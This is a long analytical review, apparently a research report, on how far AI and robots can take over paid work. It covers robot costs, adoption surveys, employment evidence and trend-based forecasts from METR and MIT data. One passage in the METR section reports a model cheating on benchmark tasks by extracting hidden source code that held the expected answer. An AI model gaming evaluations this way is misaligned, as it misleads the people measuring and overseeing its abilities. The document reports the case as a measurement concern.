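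| Price | Robots per supervisor | Cost per robot hour | Per human hour of work, at quarter speed | Per human hour of work, at 60% speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $130,000 | 5 | $19.00 | $76.00 | $31.67 |
| $37,000 | 5 | $9.70 | $38.80 | $16.17 |
| $37,000 | 20 | $5.20 | $20.80 | $8.67 |
| $20,000 | 20 | $3.50 | $14.00 | $5.83 |

If a warehouse worker costs an employer $25 an hour, the most expensive robot never pays for itself. The $37,000 robot pays for itself at 60% of human speed, which is about what DYNA's robot achieved with napkins. At a quarter of human speed, the package-sorting robot's pace, it pays for itself only if one person can supervise many machines. With five robots per supervisor, supervision alone costs $24 for the amount of work a person does in an hour, so even a free robot would save almost nothing.

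Reliability determines how many robots one person can supervise. Suppose each robot handles 150 items an hour and each failure takes a person four minutes to fix. At 95% reliability, a robot needs 30 minutes of help every hour, so one person can supervise only two. At 99%, it needs six minutes, and one person can supervise ten.

Working hours also affect cost. If the $37,000 robot works at 60% of human speed for a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, with five robots per supervisor, the work a person does in an hour costs $22.33 instead of $16.17. But long hours don't fully make up for slowness. Epoch AI finds that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so a robot that works 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in two to seven hours.

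The consultancy Roland Berger projects operating costs of $2 an hour for humanoids. The formula gives the same figure for a $20,000 robot with no supervision. To compete at that cost, the robot would also have to work at about human speed and rarely fail. Real costs would be higher because the formula leaves out installation and any damage the robot might do.

### Forecasts for robots

Forecasts of robot sales are more common than forecasts of robot ability. JPMorgan expects the US to produce 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids by 2030 and perhaps 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). If those are yearly figures and each robot lasts four years, making 400,000 a year would sustain a fleet of 1.6 million, and making 1.5 million a year would sustain 6 million. A forecaster in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* says that eliminating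 seven million jobs would take "a lot of robots".

On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Such a robot could still be too slow or unreliable to replace a worker.

Karger and colleagues tied their three scenarios for 2030 to specific abilities. Under slow progress, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Under moderate progress, they wash dishes as quickly as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. Under rapid progress, robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. That figure isn't a forecast for robots alone, because each scenario also covers research, writing and other office work, and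 a respondent could choose "moderate" because of software while still expecting robots to lag.

People who build robots disagree about how much work remains. The World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026) reports that speakers at the Davos meeting thought the core technical work was largely complete, although household robots still needed advances. At the same meeting, according to *Media Monitor*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said no humanoid company knew how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026) reports that Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August that truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if progress is slow. His caution is more credible because he has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

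The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects economic change to take longer still. His argument, which concerns adoption rather than what robots will be able to do, is that earlier technologies such as electricity and shipping containers needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

### When customers want a person

Some people care about who does the work as well as the quality of the result. A congregation may want a priest who shares its faith, and an audience may want to watch a pianist who could make a mistake. Parents may want a teacher who knows their child, and a patient may want company from someone who has chosen to be there.

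One view is that this preference will last because the person is part of what the customer is buying. People still watch human chess tournaments, though programs have beaten the best players for decades, and they still go to concerts despite having recordings. If machines make most goods cheap, people may spend more of their income on the attention of other people. Yee and colleagues expect skills in assisting and caring to change the least over the next five years, though partly because such work is hard to automate.

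The opposite view is that people often ask for a human because the machines they know are bad. Someone who hates automated phone menus may be happy with a machine that solves the problem at once. Habits can also change quickly. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that experts expected 15% of US adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030. Waymo's higher fares in 2025 suggest that some passengers would pay extra to travel without a driver.

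The two views can be right about different tasks within the same job. A care worker lifts and washes a patient, checks medicines and listens to stories about the patient's family. The patient may want a person only for the stories, and might even prefer a machine for the washing. A teacher's marking is easier to hand over to a machine than the encouragement that keeps a bored child working.

Demand for human presence also depends on price. If a human tutor costs $60 an hour and an equally good machine costs $2, a family will keep the tutor only if having a person there is worth at least $58 an hour to them. The person who receives a service often doesn't pay for it, so a government or insurer that funds elderly care may choose the machine even if the patient would rather have a person.

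A preference for people therefore seems likely to protect some work in worship, performance and care, but not every task in those occupations. It would delay adoption more than it would delay HLMI and FAOL, the milestones forecast in the AI Impacts surveys, because neither definition includes it. Machines could meet both definitions while churches, theatres and nursing homes still employed millions of people.

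## How much work AI has taken over so far

AI has spread quickly through workplaces but has taken over little of the work done there. In May 2026, 45% of US workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). They typically used it for help with some of their tasks, and few firms say it has changed how many people they employ.

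### Use, task by task

Anthropic classifies samples of conversations with Claude by the work task they resemble. Anthropic (2026) reports that in January 2025, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations, and that by November the share of occupations had risen to 49%. A task counts if it appears in the conversations, even if very few of the people who do it for a living use Claude. The 49% is therefore a measure of how widely people have tried AI, and is little evidence of how much work AI does.

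How much work people hand over to AI depends on the product. In the September 2025 edition of the index, Appel and colleagues classed about half of the use on Claude's chat service as automation, compared with 77% among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software. The June 2026 edition doesn't update this split, but it suggests that people delegate more when they move from chat to agents. Anthropic found that the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human request.

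The software that sorts conversation records usually doesn't know the user's job, which weakens any estimate by occupation. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind Equitable Growth's article, points out that OpenAI's classifier put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under editing documents, a task O*NET lists for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who polishes a contract with ChatGPT is drafting a legal document, but the record may show only editing.

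Bick and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they regularly used AI for. The sample matches the US workforce on age, education, occupation and other characteristics.

| Share of workers using AI | Occupations that reach it | Tasks that reach it |
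|---|---|---|
| Over 20% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
| Over 50% | 40% | Under 3% |
| Over 70% | 16% | None |

Reading documents to gather technical information was the task most commonly assisted by AI, at a rate of 61.3%. Nobody in the survey reported using AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients.

These rates count a worker who asks AI for one paragraph of a report the same as a worker who has it write the whole report, so they are closer to measuring augmentation than automation. They would also miss full automation, because the survey would not include tasks that workers no longer do.

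### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest international survey of executives, by a group of economists and central banks. In the March 2026 version, which covered nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used AI, and nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A revised version puts use at 78%, with a net effect on employment still close to zero, according to Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*.

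The rise from 69% to 78% may partly reflect a change in the mix of firms. The San Francisco Fed's *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* mentions plans to add central banks from more countries, which would change that mix. It also gives 78% as the February figure for US firms alone.

Other surveys produce much lower numbers for the US. Orrell reports that the World Bank found that 42.7% of US firms use AI. The US Census Bureau's figure is about 18%, up from roughly 10% before the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function rather than only in producing goods and services. Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment* that the Census survey asks about the previous two weeks, so it leaves out firms that use AI only occasionally. Most US firms are also very small, so a survey that counts every firm equally will find less AI use than one that reaches mainly larger employers.

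The surveys agree more closely on jobs. When the Census Bureau asked how AI had affected total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% of firms reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. But these are shares of firms, and one large employer that cuts thousands of jobs can outweigh hundreds of small ones that each add one job.

An average near zero can also hide changes at the firms that use AI most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that among firms that use AI, 66% use it to help with tasks and only 2% report cutting jobs. Employment tended to fall at firms that built AI into whole business functions or invested in it for their operations. Once the paper accounted for those two factors, it found no link between falling employment and workers' own use of AI for individual tasks. These findings are only correlations, since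 firms that were already shrinking might have invested in AI to save money. They still suggest that counting workers who use a chatbot is a poor way to predict job losses.

Executives in the revised survey estimate that AI has added 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity, or output per worker, over the past three years. They expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. At the first rate, a firm with 1,000 employees could do the same work after three years with about six fewer people. After three more years at the second rate, it would need about another 18 fewer.

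So far, the productivity gains from AI look small compared with the spending on it. US executives expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026. If a worker produces $150,000 a year, a 0.6% gain over three years is worth only about $900 a year. Adding the expected gains would raise this to about $3,600, so the spending makes sense mainly as an investment in future gains. The comparison is loose because it sets American spending against an international average gain, and because spending varies widely by industry. Atlanta Fed (2026) reports expected spending of $3,470 per employee in professional and business services but nearly $900 in manufacturing.

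The gains are small partly because people don't use AI for long. More than two-thirds of the executives in the March version used it regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If everyone used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and got twice as much done in that time, total output would rise by less than 4%.

### More code, but not as much more software

AI use is most advanced in programming, so programming best shows what happens after a task speeds up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting it.

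The company reached the goal in the tenth month, but AI use by individual developers doesn't clearly explain all of the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same, and found a gain of 46%. The rest of the increase came from changes that affected everyone at the same time. Some of those may also involve AI, such as automated review, so 46% could be too low. It could also be too high, because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

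According to He and colleagues, there was little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers produced more new features and bug fixes, not just routine changes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewers took on much of the added work. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

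| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company avoided delays by checking less of its output by hand. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, but this measure includes only faults that somebody notices.

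Spending rose much faster than output. By April 2026, the company was paying $856 per developer per month for Claude Code, up from $42 the previous July. If AI raised output by 46%, it accounted for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, and each of those 14 cost roughly $61 in Claude Code charges alone. That is cheap compared with a programmer's pay, provided the extra pull requests are worth having.

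According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of work by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Such a large gain in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in finished releases. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. A 180% increase makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, cutting it from 36 hours to about 13. The other 64 hours don't change, so the release takes 77 hours, which allows about 30% more releases in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the increase would be only 56%. The real split surely varies from project to project, but the other work can limit the gain even when coding is a substantial part of the job.

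The flat downloads suggest that customer demand is another limit. People have limited time to try new programs, and many of the extra releases may be minor updates or compete for the same users.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that four-fifths of the delays in Claude sessions at the company occur because an agent is waiting for a person, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Still, Anthropic finds that its staff write more code, close more sales and process more contracts. Anthropic sells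 Claude and is an unusually eager user of it, so most firms probably have smaller gains.

### Jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. One would expect this pattern if AI does the routine work that firms used to give to beginners.

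The economists compared changes within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole company can't explain the gap. But firms can also hire fewer junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, making new projects more expensive to fund. Both would hurt beginners in computing more than experienced staff, because it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them. The result held when the economists excluded technology firms, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

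The decline began soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but in September 2023 only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. AI can therefore hardly have caused much of the early decline.

The economists Humlum and Vestergaard ran a more direct test in Denmark by linking surveys about AI use to official records of jobs and pay. They found similar declines among young workers in exposed occupations, but the declines were unrelated to whether a firm had adopted AI. If AI were replacing beginners, firms that use it should have cut back more than firms that don't.

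The Danish data are strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms employ fewer people once they adopt AI. But AI could reduce employment even at a firm that never uses it. A translation agency may lose orders because its clients now use chatbots, and a company may stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people next year. Much of the Danish data also comes from a time when AI at work meant chatbots rather than agents that can finish a project.

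Firms that use AI heavily describe cuts in hiring more often than layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic has also been giving a smaller share of its technical openings to junior candidates. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that, in the earlier version of the executive survey, firms expected to make two-thirds of their job cuts by hiring fewer people.

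Layoff counts may miss most of AI's effect on jobs. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers have recently laid off or dismissed well over a million people in a typical month.

The count depends on what companies choose to say. Some firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) notes that some companies are cutting jobs even though executives see no productivity gain from AI. Other firms may keep quiet about cuts that AI did cause, for fear of angering staff or customers. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above trend, so AI may so far have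 created more construction jobs than companies say it has removed elsewhere.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported in November 2026. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attribute the gap to a lack of hiring and name AI as a possible cause.

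The actual fall is less than half of the 1.5 million, and the rest depends on the assumed trend. A trend that starts in the strong years before 2020 will make almost any later slowdown look like missing jobs. Higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and companies moving office work abroad could all have contributed. The decline also started early for AI to have caused it, as did the decline among young workers.

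Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had slipped by 6,000, according to HRD America. A rate this low rules out mass unemployment from AI at present, but it can miss smaller effects because it counts only people who are looking for work. A graduate who gives up looking and goes back to university isn't counted, and slower growth in the number of people seeking work can keep the rate low while hiring is weak. A future rise would be just as hard to attribute to AI, since an ordinary recession would also produce one.

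Workers are far more worried than these figures justify. The average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026). If they were right, about 32 million of the 160 million people in work would lose their jobs, more than 150 times Goldman's count for the past three and a half years.

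An occupation can even grow when AI takes over one of its tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said ten years earlier that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. An ageing population needs more scans, and besides reading scans, radiologists check findings against the patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report.

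### Why use trails ability

People who use AI a lot tend to think it could do more of their work than it does. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and their answers were higher on average than the share Anthropic observes people in those occupations doing with Claude. The mix of respondents may explain part of the gap, because about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

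Bick and colleagues describe the decision to use AI with a simple condition. Leaving out a term for chance, a worker uses AI for a task if

g ≥ μ + ξ

where g is the gain from using AI, μ is the cost of obstacles attached to the task, such as rules about confidential data, and ξ is the cost for that particular worker, such as learning how to use the tool. If AI would save a clerk two hours a week, the obstacles cost the equivalent of an hour and a half and learning costs another hour, the clerk will carry on as before. A better model raises g but may leave the other two terms as they were, which is why use can stand still while test scores rise.

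Access to data and fear of mistakes seem to greatly affect how much people use AI at work. Exposure scores predict that about 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but only 16.8% do. For prescribing treatments or devices, the rate is 4.9%, against a predicted 25.5%. Special education teachers, however, use AI at about twice the predicted rate (70.9% against 38.6%), as do some repair workers. Bick and colleagues suggest that people with more freedom over how they work find more uses for AI. But the survey didn't ask people for their reasons, and the figures for a single occupation can be based on a few dozen respondents.

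Habit may be as important as the task itself. The task explains only 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for it. Adding each person's general tendency to use AI raises this to 44%, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the difference. Among people who use AI at work, those who were already using it six months earlier use it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. Some of the earlier users may be keener on technology. But workers whose other tasks suit AI well are also more likely to use it for a given task, which suggests that people apply what they learn in one part of a job to the rest.

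Individual habits are easier to change than the way a company divides up its work. In Anthropic's interviews, the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. The software company that He and colleagues studied had a clear target, no limit on spending for AI tools and a staff of programmers, and it still needed ten months. Its developers also gained much less in older code (about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance) than in code from 2022 or later (44%). A bank or hospital whose main systems are decades old is therefore likely to start slowly.

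Some work also requires a licence, and then a capable system can do nothing until a regulator agrees. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, but a renewal continues a treatment that a person has already chosen. Becker's Hospital Review described the conditions in October. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and supervision loosens in stages:

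| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample each week |

The AI may be as good on its first patient as on its thousandth, but it saves the physician little time at first, because physicians check its early prescriptions to gather evidence about its error rate. At 95% confidence, 100 prescriptions without an error show only that the true error rate is below about 3%, and 500 lower that limit to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, where most mistakes do little harm. A drug that kills one patient in a thousand if wrongly chosen would need many thousands of supervised cases, and each new drug, condition and state may need its own approval.

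### Two readings of the small effects

One reading of this evidence is that AI doesn't matter much for most work. Orrell summarises an analysis by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, which found that revenue per worker and profit margins have risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of the whole economy. They find small and mixed effects on jobs, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

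The other reading is that AI adoption is still at an early stage. Most firms use AI lightly, and He and colleagues found that light users gained nothing while the heaviest users roughly tripled their output. Heavy use may partly result from being productive, so this comparison may overstate what a light user would gain by switching. The economist Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains had begun to appear in the national figures by March 2026, after a large upward revision. But an effect of 0.2 points a year is hard to detect with confidence, because statisticians revise the data by more than 0.2 points.

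The second reading fits the evidence better, mainly because most of the evidence is about systems much weaker than today's. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, has risen more than sixteenfold since October 2025. Surveys in which executives look back over the past three years therefore reveal little about what firms will do with the newest systems, and most of the studies of jobs end before those systems existed.

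But the claim that it is early can be tested only if it comes with a date. The executives in effect supplied one when they predicted that AI's contribution to productivity growth would triple over the next three years. If their answers in 2029 are still near 0.2 points even though workers use AI for many more of their tasks, the first reading will look much stronger. A contribution of 0.6 points would support the second, but it would still be far less than one would expect if machines were doing most paid work.

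## Dates from extending trends in AI performance

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster measures how AI performance has improved, assumes it will keep improving at the same rate, and calculates when it will reach a chosen level. The two best-developed measurements of this kind conflict. METR's data suggest that AI masters short tasks well before long ones, while data from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggest that it improves at both together.

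### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, most of which involve software, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the time people needed:

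probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log T))

T is the human time, and b is negative because AI tends to fail more often on longer tasks. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%.

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore describes a group of tasks and is a poor guide to the odds of success on any particular one. It measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI spends on them, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

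In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks. The 50% horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling every d days, the wait for a target is

days needed = d × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A software task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours, is about 14 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach it. The table shows when AI would succeed at half of such tasks if either trend continued.

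| Length of task for a person | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 197 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |

Requiring more reliability delays these dates. If a model's 80% horizon were an eighth of its 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have to double three times to reach the same task length, which would take about 13 months at the faster rate.

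The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the earliest date in the table anywhere from August 2026 to late 2027.

Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra guessed 24 in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

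In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks, which had become too easy for the best models, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially and gives the doubling time in the earlier results as four months.

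### How much measurement errors matter

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. With so few long tasks, the results also depend more on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

AI models can also cheat. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

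Errors like these change the horizon much more than they change the date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A consistent error as large as the differences between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but this is only 1.2 doublings and would move the date by about five months. The doubling time, which matters more for distant dates, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A possible bias that remains untested is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals.

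Successive doublings in the length of tasks AI can do are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range may exaggerate how quickly AI will progress to longer tasks.

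*How to game the METR plot* makes the more radical objection that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from choosing a logistic curve. On this view, a new model that solves just one more task will seem to continue the trend. The objection has some force when the test has few long tasks, but the horizon would still stop growing if new models stopped solving additional tasks.

### Software tests and messier work

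The choice of tasks is the larger problem for forecasting when AI could do most paid work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The human times come from people new to the project, so a "two-hour" task might take an experienced employee much less time. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, and that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

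Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons for operating programs by looking at the screen and clicking were much shorter than those for writing code. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so no single horizon can show when most work will be automated.

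Work that requires judgement is another weak point. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This progress is hard to express as a doubling time.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents help with the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running trained models).

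Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such results with the horizons that benchmarks imply. Naam converts the best September 2026 models' scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's measure, and estimates that these models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the 80% horizon at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). The gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times when Naam compares the same models. Even a 33-fold gap is five doublings, a delay of about 22 months at METR's faster rate. The delay could be longer, because Naam finds that the OpenAI horizon grew much more slowly than that rate between June and October.

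These ratios are rough, partly because the 26.7 hours is a conversion, not a METR measurement. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of them, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, the direction of the gap fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. Dates based on METR's original tasks are therefore probably too early for most office work, perhaps by years.

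### MIT's ratings of ordinary tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI on a much wider range of work. From 18,786 O*NET tasks, they used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, with all the necessary information in about 150 words. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks.

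The researchers gave the examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and limited each answer to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. They gave more than 60,000 ratings. A score of 7 or more means a manager could use the answer without edits.

| Quality | Score | Success, all models | Failure rate halves every | Projected success by 2030 |
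|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 7 or more | 60% | 2.2–2.8 years | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker | 8 or more | 49.7% | 2.3–3.1 years | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 9 | 27% | 3.2–4.5 years | 78–91% |

The bottom row most closely matches the definitions of AGI and HLMI that require machines to outperform people. AI met the standard in that row about half as often as it produced something usable.

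Like METR, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to success and task length. For minimally sufficient work, the result is

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T))

With T in minutes, this gives a success rate of 68% for a ten-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task (nearly 17 hours). Making a task a hundred times longer reduces the success rate by only 13 percentage points.

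The best models improved on tasks of all lengths. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, their success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

### Extending the MIT trend to 2030

At a 70% success rate, 30% of attempts fail. If that failure rate halves about every two and a half years, it will drop to 15% by early 2028 and 7.5% by the second half of 2030, for a success rate of 92.5%.

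Mertens and colleagues use a slightly different calculation, based on odds. A 60% success rate means 1.5 successes for every failure, and a 70% rate means 2.33. That increase took AI five quarters, so the odds grew by about 42% a year. After five more years at that pace, AI would succeed almost 14 times for every failure, or 93% of the time. The published range of 88% to 97% covers tasks of different lengths.

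The projection depends on the choice of curve. Success rates rose by at least eight percentage points a year, and a straight line at that pace would reach 100% in mid-2029. On the logistic curve, progress slows as success approaches 100%, because each further gain must come from the few tasks AI still fails. The researchers tried another curve that also slows near 100% and got similar projections. But their data include too few success rates in that range to determine which curve is right there.

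### Errors across dependent steps

A success rate of 97% sounds close to full automation, but many projects consist of tasks that depend on one another. An analyst might collect figures, clean them, build a model and write a report from its output, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the result. If a project has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole project succeeds with probability

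pⁿ

If each of twenty steps succeeds 97% of the time, all twenty therefore succeed only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). At 88% per step, the bottom of the 2030 range, all twenty succeed 8% of the time.

To complete the whole project 90% of the time, the AI would have to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. On the MIT trend, the success rate would take around five more years to rise from 97% to 99.5%. This agrees with the researchers' own rough estimate that AI could do most of these tasks almost perfectly, at the quality of an average worker, by 2035.

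The calculation is too pessimistic if the AI can find and fix its own mistakes. If it corrected half of them before moving on, each step would succeed 98.5% of the time and the whole project 74% of the time. A person who checks the work halfway through could also raise the success rate, though this would take some of their time. The rate would also be higher if errors tended to cluster in the same projects, because fewer projects would then fail.

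### Steep and flat curves

If longer tasks differed only in having more dependent steps, success rates should fall quickly as tasks get longer. They fall quickly in METR's data but hardly at all in MIT's. Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original results and found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the −0.27 in their own data. The table shows what each slope would mean for an AI that succeeds at 60% of 90-minute tasks.

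| Time a person needs | Success on the flat curve | Success on the steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 90 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 15 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 150 hours | 47% | 15% |

Mertens and colleagues rule out several explanations for the difference. Leaving out the shortest tasks in METR's set, some of which take only seconds, changes its slope only to −0.99. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take could explain the difference only if the typical error were 5.5-fold. The curves for individual models are also mostly flat, so the result doesn't come from mixing strong models with weak ones.

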